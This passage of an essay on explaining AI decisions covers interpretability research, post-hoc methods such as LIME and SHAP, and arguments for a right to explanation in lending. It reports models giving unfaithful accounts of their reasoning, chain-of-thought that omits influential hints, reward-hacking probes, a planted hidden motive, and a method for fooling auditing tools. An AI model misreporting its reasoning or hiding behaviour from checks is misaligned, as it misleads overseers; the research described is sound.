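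The last step matters most because all the earlier steps describe a replacement model, not the original. Without error nodes, the best replacement for a small 18-layer test model chose the same next word as the original only half the time, on prompts selected to exclude very easy words. Adding error nodes makes the replacement's output match the original's, but nobody can interpret those nodes.

The Dallas example passed the test. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and activated California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model then completed the sentence with "Sacramento". That would be hard to explain unless the model used a representation of the state to reach its answer.

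Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgement about a small model from 2024, and they write that even their successes, which are the cases they published, capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs also explain attention only partly, because they include the information that the model moved between words but not why it moved it. When Lindsey and colleagues studied how the model finds the opposite of "small" in French, a crucial interaction depended on this missing part. They most consistently found that the mechanisms were complex, and they concluded that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe them faithfully.

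### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

The clearest success is in tracing how the model added 36 and 59. It used two parallel routes. One estimated the total, with features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" feeding into a feature for a total near 92. The other found the last digit, with a feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 leading to "ends in 5". Together they gave the correct answer, 95, which is near 92 and ends in 5.

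The last-digit feature behaved like an entry in a memorised addition table. It was also active, unexpectedly, on columns of astronomical measurements and on a reference to volume 36 of a journal, where the model had to predict the year of publication. The journal began in 1960, so the year of volume 36 was 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

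They then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is how schools teach addition, but the graph contained nothing like it. The researchers computed a second graph for the longer conversation and found the same features as before, so the model had not switched to the school method in the conversation that included the question.

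The reply soundly justifies the answer, since anyone who follows the steps will see that 95 is correct. But apart from the sum of 6 and 9, it does not accurately describe how the model calculated it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through many small weight adjustments that no text describes. A model can therefore give a fluent explanation that is correct about the subject but wrong about how the model reached its answer.

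### Translating activations into words

Since then, the leading teams have partly changed direction. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems of immediate practical use, as Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic's team followed. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, and that it now prioritizes work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining the mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text was proving tractable.

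The difficulty of tracing hidden layers is one reason to use tools that explain less but work now. Another is that AI companies have been relying on models' written reasoning to spot bad behaviour, and Lindsey reports that newer models do more of their problem-solving without writing it down.

A good example of the new approach comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They make two copies of a language model. The first copy receives a set of activations from the original model and writes a short text about them. The second copy receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards the pair for a close match:

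$$\text{loss} = \text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h}(\text{text}) \rVert^2$$

The researchers' systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. They get readable text by first training both copies on ordinary summaries, and then have to show separately that the content is informative.

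An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The texts referred to Russian well before any appeared in the answer, as though the user were really a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers. In another test, they rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The texts suggested that the model had computed this answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph confirmed it.

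The texts also contain made-up details. For one prompt about a rabbit and a carrot, the system produced a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false statements about the prompt at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. General themes were more reliable than details, so they advise reading for themes and checking anything important by other means. That is workable for an engineer looking for leads, but such errors would be dangerous in a letter to a refused borrower, which might correctly report "signs of money trouble" and then name a missed payment that never happened.

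The method also misses a lot. In a test described in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an automated auditor discovered a motive that researchers had planted in a model 12–15% of the time with the method's texts, and less than 3% of the time without them. The method requires a lot of computation too, because it generates hundreds of words or word pieces for each set of activations it describes.

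Tools that take less effort to use can help a developer detect that a concept is present, but not find out how the network arrived at it. One is the probe, a simple test for a single concept that researchers choose in advance. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect when a model is gaming its task instead of doing it. Another is the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an intermediate layer is making the model more likely to produce. When a model is asked for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, the lens detects "France", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens mainly by discarding the noisiest activations from the average it uses.

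### What "even developers cannot trace it" means now

The slogan does not distinguish between tracing a mechanism, predicting behaviour and giving a reason. The sum 36 + 59 shows how these differ. Anyone can predict the model's answer by running it. Tracing the mechanism required a replacement model with millions of features and a lot of manual labelling. The reason 95 is correct is the one taught in school, but the model did not calculate the answer that way.

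In lending, too, predicting a network's decisions, tracing their causes and justifying them are separate tasks. A developer can predict how a network will treat renters by testing it on invented ones, without labeling any of its units. A full trace of one refusal might end at some pattern in the timing of card payments, which caused the refusal but which a bank would not want to defend as a reason. The bank may also have an excellent reason to refuse that played no part in the network's calculation, such as debts that already take up most of the applicant's income. Better tracing would expose both situations, but it would not put a good reason into the network's calculation in either case.

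Developers can follow every multiplication behind an output, so the claim that they cannot trace it is literally false. For some outputs of a commercial language model, they have also identified intermediate steps and confirmed them by intervening in the model. The claim is true if tracing means giving a complete account, in terms people understand, of any output someone asks about. As of December 2026, nobody can do that for a large network, and one of the best-equipped teams has stopped treating it as the main goal.

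The slogan is too strong when people apply it to every model, since a short table of points hides nothing of this kind. It is also too strong when people treat the difficulty as permanent, as Tran does. Neither the tracing of 2025 nor Cammarata's estimates would have looked likely in 2023, so the size of the models alone isn't enough reason to predict that the difficulty will last. It isn't safe to predict that it will end either, since Lindsey's team does not yet consider its text-based tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

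These methods are harder still to apply to credit models. Researchers could train a sparse dictionary on the activations of any network, including one that reads bank transactions. But they label each feature by reading the passages of text that activate it, and several thousand payment histories are much harder to sum up in a phrase. Natural language autoencoders have a bigger problem, because they start as copies of the model under study and rely on its ability to write. A network trained only on payments cannot write, so someone would have to connect its copy to a separate language model and then show that the resulting descriptions were accurate.

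So if a bank uses such a network and says its developers cannot trace a particular refusal, it is probably right. But it could still remove the missed payment from the applicant's file, run the network again and tell her whether the decision changes.

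## What an explanation of an output can be

The bank's test with the missed payment is a simple post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains an output after the model has produced it, without simplifying the model. Attribution graphs examine the inside of the network, while the methods in this section mostly use only the scores it returns for the files it is given. According to *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026), LIME and SHAP are the most common of these methods in practice, with over 100,000 citations combined.

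### Local or global, faithful or plausible

A global explanation describes how a model treats everyone, as SCHUFA's table of twelve criteria does. A local explanation covers one output. The leaflet formula from the loan example, 3x₁ − 4x₂ − 1, matches the network for the refused applicant and for people with similar figures, but not for everyone. It is therefore a correct local explanation of her score but a wrong global explanation of the network. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, add that a feature can matter a great deal across a population and hardly at all in one person's case.

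An explanation is faithful if it matches how the model produced the output, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 was plausible but mostly unfaithful. A faithful explanation can be implausible, for instance if a refusal depended on the timing of someone's card payments. An explanation can have both properties without justifying the decision, which requires showing that the decision was right.

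Someone who is refused a loan can judge whether the lender's explanation is plausible, but she can't judge whether it is faithful to the model without access to the model. A lender that wants to satisfy its customers therefore has a stronger incentive to make its explanations plausible than faithful.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the inputs that would have produced a different decision, with the other inputs unchanged. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives roughly this example: "You were refused because your income was £30,000; with £45,000 you would have got the loan." Such an explanation describes how the decision depends on facts about the person and leaves out the model's internal logic.

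Training holds the past files fixed and adjusts the weights. The search for a counterfactual holds the weights fixed and adjusts the file:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's real file, $x'$ the altered one, $f$ the model and $y'$ the score she needs. The first term penalises an altered file that misses the target, and the search keeps raising $\lambda$ until the miss is small enough. The second term keeps the altered file close to the real one. Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring closeness like this:

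$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

$\text{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, a measure of how much that feature usually varies from person to person. Dividing by it makes a change in a highly variable feature count for less.

The refused applicant needs a score of 1.5. If her debt stays at €20,000, she reaches it with an income of €35,000, where $h_1$ is 1 and $h_2$ is 0.5. If her income stays at €30,000, she reaches it with a debt of €16,250. Both statements are true, and which one the formula selects depends on how much incomes and debts vary among the lender's other customers. Suppose both have a median absolute deviation of €10,000. The distance is then 0.5 for the change in income and 0.375 for the change in debt, so the lender would cite debt in its letter. If the deviation for debts were €5,000 instead, the distance for debt would double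 to 0.75 and the lender would cite income.

The letter changes again if the measure is the sum of the squared changes, with no adjustment for how features vary. This measure favours small changes spread across the whole file, so the nearest approval is an income of €31,800 and a debt of €17,600. Wachter and colleagues prefer their own measure partly because it tends to change few features, which makes the result easier to state. They also suggest giving people several counterfactuals, since the smallest change may not be one a particular person can make.

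They tried the method on a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. The network had two hidden layers of 20 units and 941 weights. Their first attempt, which used the squared measure, treated race as a continuous number and proposed meaningless values such as −0.3. The results became readable after they restricted race to the dataset's two values, "black" and "white", and adopted their preferred measure. One student, recorded as black, had an exam score of 28. To get an average prediction, that student would have had to score 33.5 and be white.

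That result shows that the network's treatment of the student depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race out does not show that race had no effect, because it reveals only some of the facts that a decision depends on. The search never proposed a change of race for white students, although race affected their predictions too. Similarly, a lender could truthfully tell a black applicant that €5,000 more income would have been enough, without telling her whether her race had counted against her.

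The search also treats features as independent. An applicant who changes jobs to earn €35,000 may also shorten her time with her current employer, and she may then not get the approval that the explanation predicted. Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave out such links, because an accurate causal model is hard to build and to explain to a layperson. They are more cautious about images, where the nearest altered input is often a picture with tiny changes that no camera would produce.

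### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, replaces the model with a simpler one that is accurate near a single case. Ribeiro and colleagues invent many variations on the person's file and run each through the model. They then fit a simple formula $g$ to the results, giving more weight to the variations closest to the original:

$$\arg\min_{g}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

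The sum measures how badly $g$ approximates the model $f$ on the variations $z$. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ from the real file grows, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly it shrinks. The penalty $\Omega$ keeps $g$ simple, for example by limiting the number of features it uses. For text, the variations are copies of the document with some words removed.

Near the refused applicant, the network's score rises by 3 for every €10,000 of income and falls by 4 for every €10,000 of debt. LIME recovers these slopes exactly if the variations stay close enough to her file that both hidden values remain positive. With wider variations it gets different slopes. Suppose it uses her own file and four others, which score 3 with €10,000 more income, −2 with €10,000 less income, −3 with €10,000 more debt and 3 with €10,000 less debt. The best straight-line fit then has slopes of +2.5 for income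 and −3 for debt. The slopes changed only because the variations were wider, and a letter based on them would not normally mention that choice. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found several sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations that users should not overlook.

LIME can still be very useful to a developer. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94% accuracy on posts held back for testing. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. This was a quirk of the data that the test posts shared, so relying on it did not lower the program's measured accuracy.

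### Shapley values and the choice of reference

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use them for feature attribution, which divides responsibility for an output among the inputs. Their method is called SHAP. The idea is to start from a reference, such as the average customer, switch its features one at a time to the applicant's values, and record how much the score moves at each switch. Because the order of the switches can affect the result, the method averages over all orders:

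$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

$F$ is the set of all features, and $f(S)$ is the score when the features in $S$ have the applicant's values and the other features have the reference's values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$.

We can compare the refused applicant with someone who earns €40,000 and owes €10,000, whose score is 5. If we lower the income to €30,000 first, the score falls from 5 to 3, a drop of 2. If we lower it after raising the debt to €20,000, the score falls from 3 to 0, a drop of 3. The average drop is 2.5, so income gets −2.5. The same calculation gives −2.5 for debt, and together they account for the whole difference of 5.

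Other people also score 5, however, and comparing her with them gives different answers:

| Reference applicant | Reference's score | Attributed to income | Attributed to debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns €40,000, owes €10,000 | 5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Earns €50,000, owes €20,000 | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Earns €30,000, owes nothing | 5 | 0 | −5 |

The arithmetic is right in every row. Each row explains why she scored 0 when a particular other person scored 5, and the explanation depends on who that person is. The second reference owes the same as she does, so debt can't account for any of the difference between their scores.

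Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only attributions of their type with three reasonable properties: the shares add up to the difference from the reference, a missing feature gets no share, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. The proof shows that there is one such attribution for each reference, and the lender picks the reference, so it doesn't show that there is one correct attribution, as is sometimes thought. If a lender compared each woman only with other women, the method would attribute nothing to sex, however much the model relied on it.

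In practice the reference is usually a sample of the training data, which is a sensible default but not the only option. Methods that measure slightly different things can give opposite answers about whether a feature raised or lowered a prediction. Rawal and colleagues explained a model's prediction that a 30-year-old had a 23.5% chance of diabetes. SHAP showed the person's age raising the estimate, while their own method, which measures how much knowing a feature helps predict the model's output, showed it lowering the estimate. Both methods ranked blood glucose as the most important feature.

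### Saliency maps that ignored the model

Until the late 2010s, researchers often judged explanation methods by whether the results looked right, especially with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that don't depend on how the maps look.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports two tests of whether a saliency map reflects what a network has learned. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back. This destroys what the network learned, so a faithful map should change a lot. The second trains a network on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. A faithful map of this network should differ from that of a network trained on the correct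 labels.

Simple gradients and GradCAM passed, but Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed in the first test, however much of the network was random. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that highlights outlines, such as a bird's, without using a trained model. Integrated gradients, another popular method, fell in between. The bird remained visible in its maps after much of the network was random, but the maps no longer matched the earlier ones on which pixels counted for the classification and which counted against it.

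This result is now old, and it changed practice to some extent. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses the randomisation test to check a new method, and the method passes. The test can only rule methods out, though, because a map that changes with the weights depends on the model in some way but may still misrepresent it.

### Hiding a biased model from LIME and SHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) dropped the sanity checks' assumption that everyone was honest. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, they asked how a company could deploy a discriminatory model if it knew that a regulator would examine the model with these tools.

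LIME and SHAP both feed the model invented files, which tend to look odd because a random variation on a real borrower's file might combine features in ways that real borrowers never do. Slack and colleagues exploited this by combining a discriminatory model and a harmless one with a detector that predicts whether a file is real. The system uses the discriminatory model when the detector classifies a file as real and the harmless model otherwise, so real people get discriminatory decisions while the explanation tools mostly test the harmless model.

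They tested this on records of 6,172 defendants whom COMPAS had scored, on crime statistics for 1,994 communities and on 1,000 German loan applicants. In the COMPAS test, the discriminatory model decided by race alone, yet LIME ranked an irrelevant, made-up feature as the most important for every defendant in the test group. SHAP was harder to fool, but race was no longer the top-ranked feature for 84% of them. Real people got the same decisions with the disguise against LIME as without it. The disguise against SHAP was less precise and changed between 9% and 25% of decisions, depending on the dataset.

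Researchers have worked on defences since then, and *SHLIME* (2025) is a recent attempt. Rawal and colleagues instead use a method that learns from the decisions a system has already made about real people, so there are no invented files for a detector to find. A regulator with the same records could also skip explanations and compare how often the system approves people of each race. This comparison would immediately expose the disguised model. Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2017 that large-scale statistics were probably better for finding systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

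### Why an attribution of zero can mislead

An honest lender can mislead people with these methods too. The refused applicant in the second row of the table would have got the loan if she had paid off €3,750 of her debt. But her debt gets a Shapley value of 0, so she might reasonably conclude that it made no difference.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this is a general problem. Their theorem covers methods that are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference from the reference. The methods must also be linear, meaning that if features don't interact in the model, each gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. Now suppose a person sees only the attributions and wants to know something about the model near one file, such as whether a higher income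 would raise the score. Call the test's success rate for one possible answer its specificity and its success rate for the other its sensitivity, both in the worst case. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Guessing at random achieves the same. Someone who flips a coin gets 0.5 for both.

The reason is easiest to see in a model with only one input, where completeness forces the attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the reference's score. The attribution therefore depends only on the scores at those two points, and the same attribution is possible whether the score rises or falls as the input increases from the applicant's value. Bilodeau and colleagues show that neural networks are flexible enough to produce either pattern, and that the same freedom exists with many inputs.

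This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on trained networks. The researchers therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables (including one of credit applications) and three of images. For 20 examples per dataset, they checked whether each method could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tables, probably because they look only at the model's behaviour near the example. On images, all the methods were close to chance.

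One response is to attribute the output to groups of features rather than to individual features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a similar impossibility for even simpler functions with a single group of correlated features, but shows that grouped attributions avoid the problem. It also proposes networks that produce these attributions themselves.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model many times. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 queries were enough to detect over 90% of meaningful sensitivities without false alarms, provided the output can't change abruptly. A bank can run that many queries on its own credit model, but an outsider who pays for each query may not be able to afford them. Rawal and colleagues found that even a single explanation takes thousands of queries with LIME and hundreds with SHAP. The theorem matters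 most for the applicant, who receives a list of attributions and can't query the model at all.

### What a lawyer made of the highlighted text

Faithfulness and plausibility can diverge in tests as well as in principle. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a language model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, using 1,573 cases with a violation and as many without. They then used two methods, MaRC and ISR, to pick out the passages in each case that supposedly drove the prediction.

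An experiment tested whether the passages were faithful, meaning that they drove the model's prediction. If they did, the model should reach the prediction with nearly the same confidence from those passages alone, and should lose confidence without them. MaRC scored 0.61 on the first measure and 0.78 on the second, against 0.25 and 0.45 for passages chosen at random. One legal expert then read the passages from ten cases and judged whether they supported a finding of violation and whether they were enough to establish one. ISR's passages failed on both counts in nine cases and MaRC's in seven.

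Many of the passages were fragments, such as dates, paragraph numbers and clauses with no subject. Another lawyer picked out passages from the same cases by hand, choosing whole paragraphs that told the story in order. The lawyer's selections totalled 3,959 words and word pieces, compared with 5,183 for MaRC's.

Namazov and colleagues lean towards concluding that the model predicted violations for reasons no lawyer would accept, but the evidence also fits the possibility that the methods wrongly identify what the model used. MaRC chooses passages by optimising for nearly the same two properties that the faithfulness measures reward, so its high scores partly result from its design. When the model classified cases from MaRC's passages alone, its score on a standard accuracy measure fell from 0.77 to 0.58, not far above the 0.51 it got from random passages. A third test of faithfulness ranked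 the two methods in the opposite order. Ten cases and one judge are also a small sample, and Namazov and colleagues explain that expert time had already cost thousands of euros.

Other researchers judge explanations by how well they agree with people. Rawal and colleagues compared the passages that several methods highlighted in court judgments with those that human annotators had marked as important. Their own method scored 0.77, SHAP 0.74, LIME 0.62 and random highlighting 0.47. This agreement shows that people would recognise the highlights as relevant, but not that the model relied on them, because a model may reach its output from text that no annotator would think to mark.

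### A language model's written reasoning

Language models can write their own explanations. Many now produce a long passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The way this passage is produced does not guarantee that it records how the model reached its answer, though it reads as if it does. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) applies the same standard as above, treating the written steps as faithful to the extent that they correspond to the process that produced the answer.

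Since that process is hard to observe, researchers look for behaviour that doesn't fit the model's written reasoning. They may ask a model whether one river is longer than another, and then ask the reverse, when both answers can't be yes. A model that answers yes both times, with a sensible-looking argument each time, has evidently not relied on those arguments alone. Researchers may also cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake. If the final answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the missing or altered steps.

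The most widely discussed experiments use hints. Researchers ask a model the same question once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that the user believes a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that the open-weight reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 mentioned such hints only 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) reported 74.8% for the same model.

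Such a large gap for one model suggests that neither number is a stable property of DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* cites earlier work that found that faithfulness varies with the task and the structure of the reasoning. Models trained to reason at length do seem to be more faithful than ordinary ones, and *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* also found them more faithful, though not entirely so. Even a model that mentions every hint could leave out something else that affected its answer, and these experiments would miss it because they look only for the influence that the researchers planted.

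A lender could run the same kind of test on a language model that assesses applications and writes the reasons for each decision. If the reasons for a refusal mentioned only income and debt, the lender could change the applicant's postcode and run the model again. If the refusal became an approval, the written reasons would have left out a deciding factor, however sensible they sounded. A single run might not settle this, since language models can answer differently between runs, but repeated runs would.

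### Models that need no separate explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin concluded from such problems in 2019 that developers should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. As Slack and colleagues summarise her argument, post-hoc explanations are not necessarily faithful to the model, and they present correlations rather than information about the original computation. If an explanation matched the model on every file, it would be a simpler version of the model, and the lender could use it directly. Otherwise, some people will get a wrong explanation without knowing it.

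Defenders of post-hoc methods accept part of this. Lundberg and Lee write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". They use approximations for complex models because they think these often predict best on large modern datasets. Rudin denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate, at least for tabular data with meaningful features.

The evidence from lending doesn't settle whether Rudin's claim is right. Nubank's deep network did better than the tree model it replaced, but that model was a long series of trees, which also needs a separate explanation, so the comparison doesn't test her claim. SCHUFA's experience comes closer to a test, and there the simplifications made for interpretability cancelled out the gain from fresher data. In Rudin's favor, Bilodeau and colleagues found local methods more successful on tables than on images and suspect that the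 networks had learned fairly simple functions from the tables. If so, a simple model could have performed about as well.

The loss of accuracy also depends on whether we compare scores or decisions. Suppose the lender replaced its network with the formula 3x₁ − 4x₂ − 1 and kept the cut-off at 1.5. Many customers would get a different score, but very few would get a different decision. The decisions would differ only for a narrow group with modest incomes and small debts, such as someone who earns €10,000 and owes nothing. That person scores 1 with the network and is refused the loan, but scores 2 with the formula and is approved. Whether the formula's decisions are less accurate depends only on how often people in that group repay, which the lender could check in its records before claiming that it needs the network.

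The interpretable alternative is less obvious for raw transactions, free text and images, because someone first has to decide which features to extract. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a linear formula with hundreds of features is no easier to understand than many black boxes. People who can read a model may still misjudge it. Wachter and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers relied mainly on features that people considered fair, and the resulting model was less accurate and slightly more racially biased.

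## Why a person might be owed an explanation

A lender could accept everything that researchers have learned about explanation methods and still ask why it owes an applicant any explanation. People put up with unexplained refusals all the time. Nobody has to say why they turned down a second date, and many employers never say why they rejected a CV. The case for treating some refusals differently usually rests on three premises:

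1. People have a strong interest in understanding decisions that seriously affect them, and in getting wrong ones corrected.
2. Institutions that make such decisions must respect this interest.
3. An institution cannot respect it while deciding by means of an opaque system.

The conclusion is that the institution must either make its decisions intelligible or stop using the system. A lender that cannot explain its network could comply by giving it up. The premises do not specify who must understand the decision or what they must understand about it. Defenders of the argument disagree about both because they disagree about why the interest matters.

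### Informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, begins with Josef K., whom the state arrests and executes in Kafka's *The Trial* without telling him the charge. Her real example is Washington, D.C., which introduced a model in 2009 to identify poor teachers and used its scores to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and fired teachers could find nobody to tell them why they had lost their jobs.

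Josef K. and the teachers lacked what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to look after one's own interests inside an institution. It includes having a say in the rules, adjusting one's behaviour to them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes. She takes her account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On this account, a right limits what decision-makers may do, and the limit is justified if it protects a weighty interest under threat, if nothing else would protect that interest equally well, and if the burden is tolerable. The right to explanation applies only in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid. These include private institutions that distribute important goods, so a bank may owe people an explanation. The right does not cover personal decisions such as whom to date.

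Vredenburgh wants the decision-maker to state its rule and the main reasons for having it, which she calls a normative explanation. To help people plan, the decision-maker should also tell them what generally causes the outcome it is looking for, such as loan repayment. She does not ask for a trace of the network, or even for a counterfactual.

Robodebt, the Australian government's automated search for overpaid benefits, shows how much people can learn from knowing a program's general rule. The program spread each claimant's yearly income evenly over the year's fortnights. If a fruit picker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, the program would put her income at A$1,000 in every fortnight. It could then calculate that she owed money, even though she had truthfully reported no income for half of those fortnights. Once campaigners had publicised the method,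 people could show that their debt notices were wrong without knowing how the program had handled their own files.

Some people would need help to use such information. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, kept getting rejected for low-skill jobs and learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh doubts that most applicants would have got that far, since they would not know what the employer thought the test measured or whether the test did measure it. She therefore includes free help from experts in the right to an explanation. Caseworkers used to give welfare claimants in Indiana similar help. After the state automated eligibility checks, claimants received notices citing "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call to find out which form or signature was missing.

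The proposal is weakest where the decision-maker uses a deep network, because someone then has to work out the rule. Vredenburgh suggests building a simpler model with explicit rules and testing whether its outputs match the network's. The leaflet formula for the toy loan network is a model of this kind, and it gives some applicants the wrong score. Causal advice has a related problem. An applicant who learns that people with less debt repay more reliably might pay off €5,000, become a safer borrower and still be refused again, because the network responds mainly to the timing of her card payments.

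Vredenburgh accepts that some systems will allow only abstract and somewhat inaccurate explanations, and she thinks whether these are enough depends on the stakes. If an institution imposes serious harms or distributes goods people are entitled to, she would rule out opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to satisfy them. If it distributes benefits people compete for, she would accept a rougher explanation, provided it leaves the competitors equally well placed. She treats credit as closer to an entitlement, at least as US law handles it, so a lender using a network that can't be explained would have to replace it.

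*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote 2026) surveys Vredenburgh's critics. Some think she asks more of institutions than we expect of service industries, public policy or even good science. Others think laypeople lack the statistical training to use an explanation of an algorithm. Free access to experts would help, but it would also make the right more expensive, and Vredenburgh doesn't estimate the cost.

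### Legitimate authority

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, focuses more on the public than on the applicant. He argues that those who use algorithms to govern people must get good results, follow proper procedures, and have the right to decide in the first place. He adds a publicity requirement, which is that a reasonably competent member of the community must be able to find out whether they meet these standards.

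Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record of whom it chose. The next day, none of them can show that they may issue a fine. He thinks the town has failed to give them any authority, because part of having authority is that people can recognise it. One could reply that the constables have authority but can't prove it, in which case publicity would safeguard legitimacy without being part of it.

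Lazar thinks the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community. They must be able to explain their system when the community asks, but they need not explain every decision. Explaining the system means showing which rules it applies, what data it learned from, whether it treats like cases alike, how easily a small change in the data would reverse its decisions, and who authorised whom to use it. Lazar says none of this requires a technical account of the model's inner workings. Nor need it help people game the system, because elected representatives can hear sensitive explanations in private. The Dutch state, for example, could have explained SyRI's indicators privately to members of parliament without publishing them.

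This argument may give the individual very little. Lazar thinks that if a system refuses someone for good reasons but its operators have no authority to use it, that person will often have no complaint of her own, though the public will. It is also unclear how much of the argument applies to lending. A single bank deciding whom to lend to is hardly governing anyone, though a credit agency whose score most banks and phone companies consult comes closer to doing so.

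Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, develops Lazar's idea but changes what legitimacy means. For Lazar, it depends on whether those in power actually act within proper limits. Abiri uses the sociological sense, in which power is legitimate if the people under it widely believe that it is. He cites the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when the authorities give reasons they can understand. Opacity is therefore a defect even in a system that is always accurate, because people who see no reasons will think its decisions arbitrary.

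When nobody can explain individual decisions, Abiri would accept substitutes. Deployers could publish stable principles on what the model is for and what it will not do, send short letters of reasons after important decisions, and offer a predictable way to have decisions reviewed. It is unclear where the reasons in these letters would come from if nobody can explain the decision. Presumably they would justify the decision instead of describing how the model reached it. A focus on belief would also strengthen deployers' existing incentive to prefer plausible letters to faithful ones. Lazar's version is safer in this respect because he requires justified understanding, not just a feeling of understanding.

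### Dignity

An unexplained refusal can feel insulting even to someone who couldn't use the explanation. The argument from dignity tries to account for this, drawing on Kant's principle that we must never treat a person merely as a means. A person can understand reasons and respond to them, so an institution that sorts her without being able to give any treats her as an object.

If this is right, the lender owes the explanation to the applicant personally, and a parliamentary committee cannot receive it on her behalf. The explanation must say why the lender refused her application, since a statement of general policy would not address her as an individual. The lender owes it even if she has no right of appeal and cannot improve her credit file.

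Jongepier and Keymolen (2022) argue in *Explanation and agency* that people have a general moral right to an explanation when choices they do not understand significantly affect their capacity to deliberate about their own lives. They hold that this right applies whether a machine or a human made the choice.

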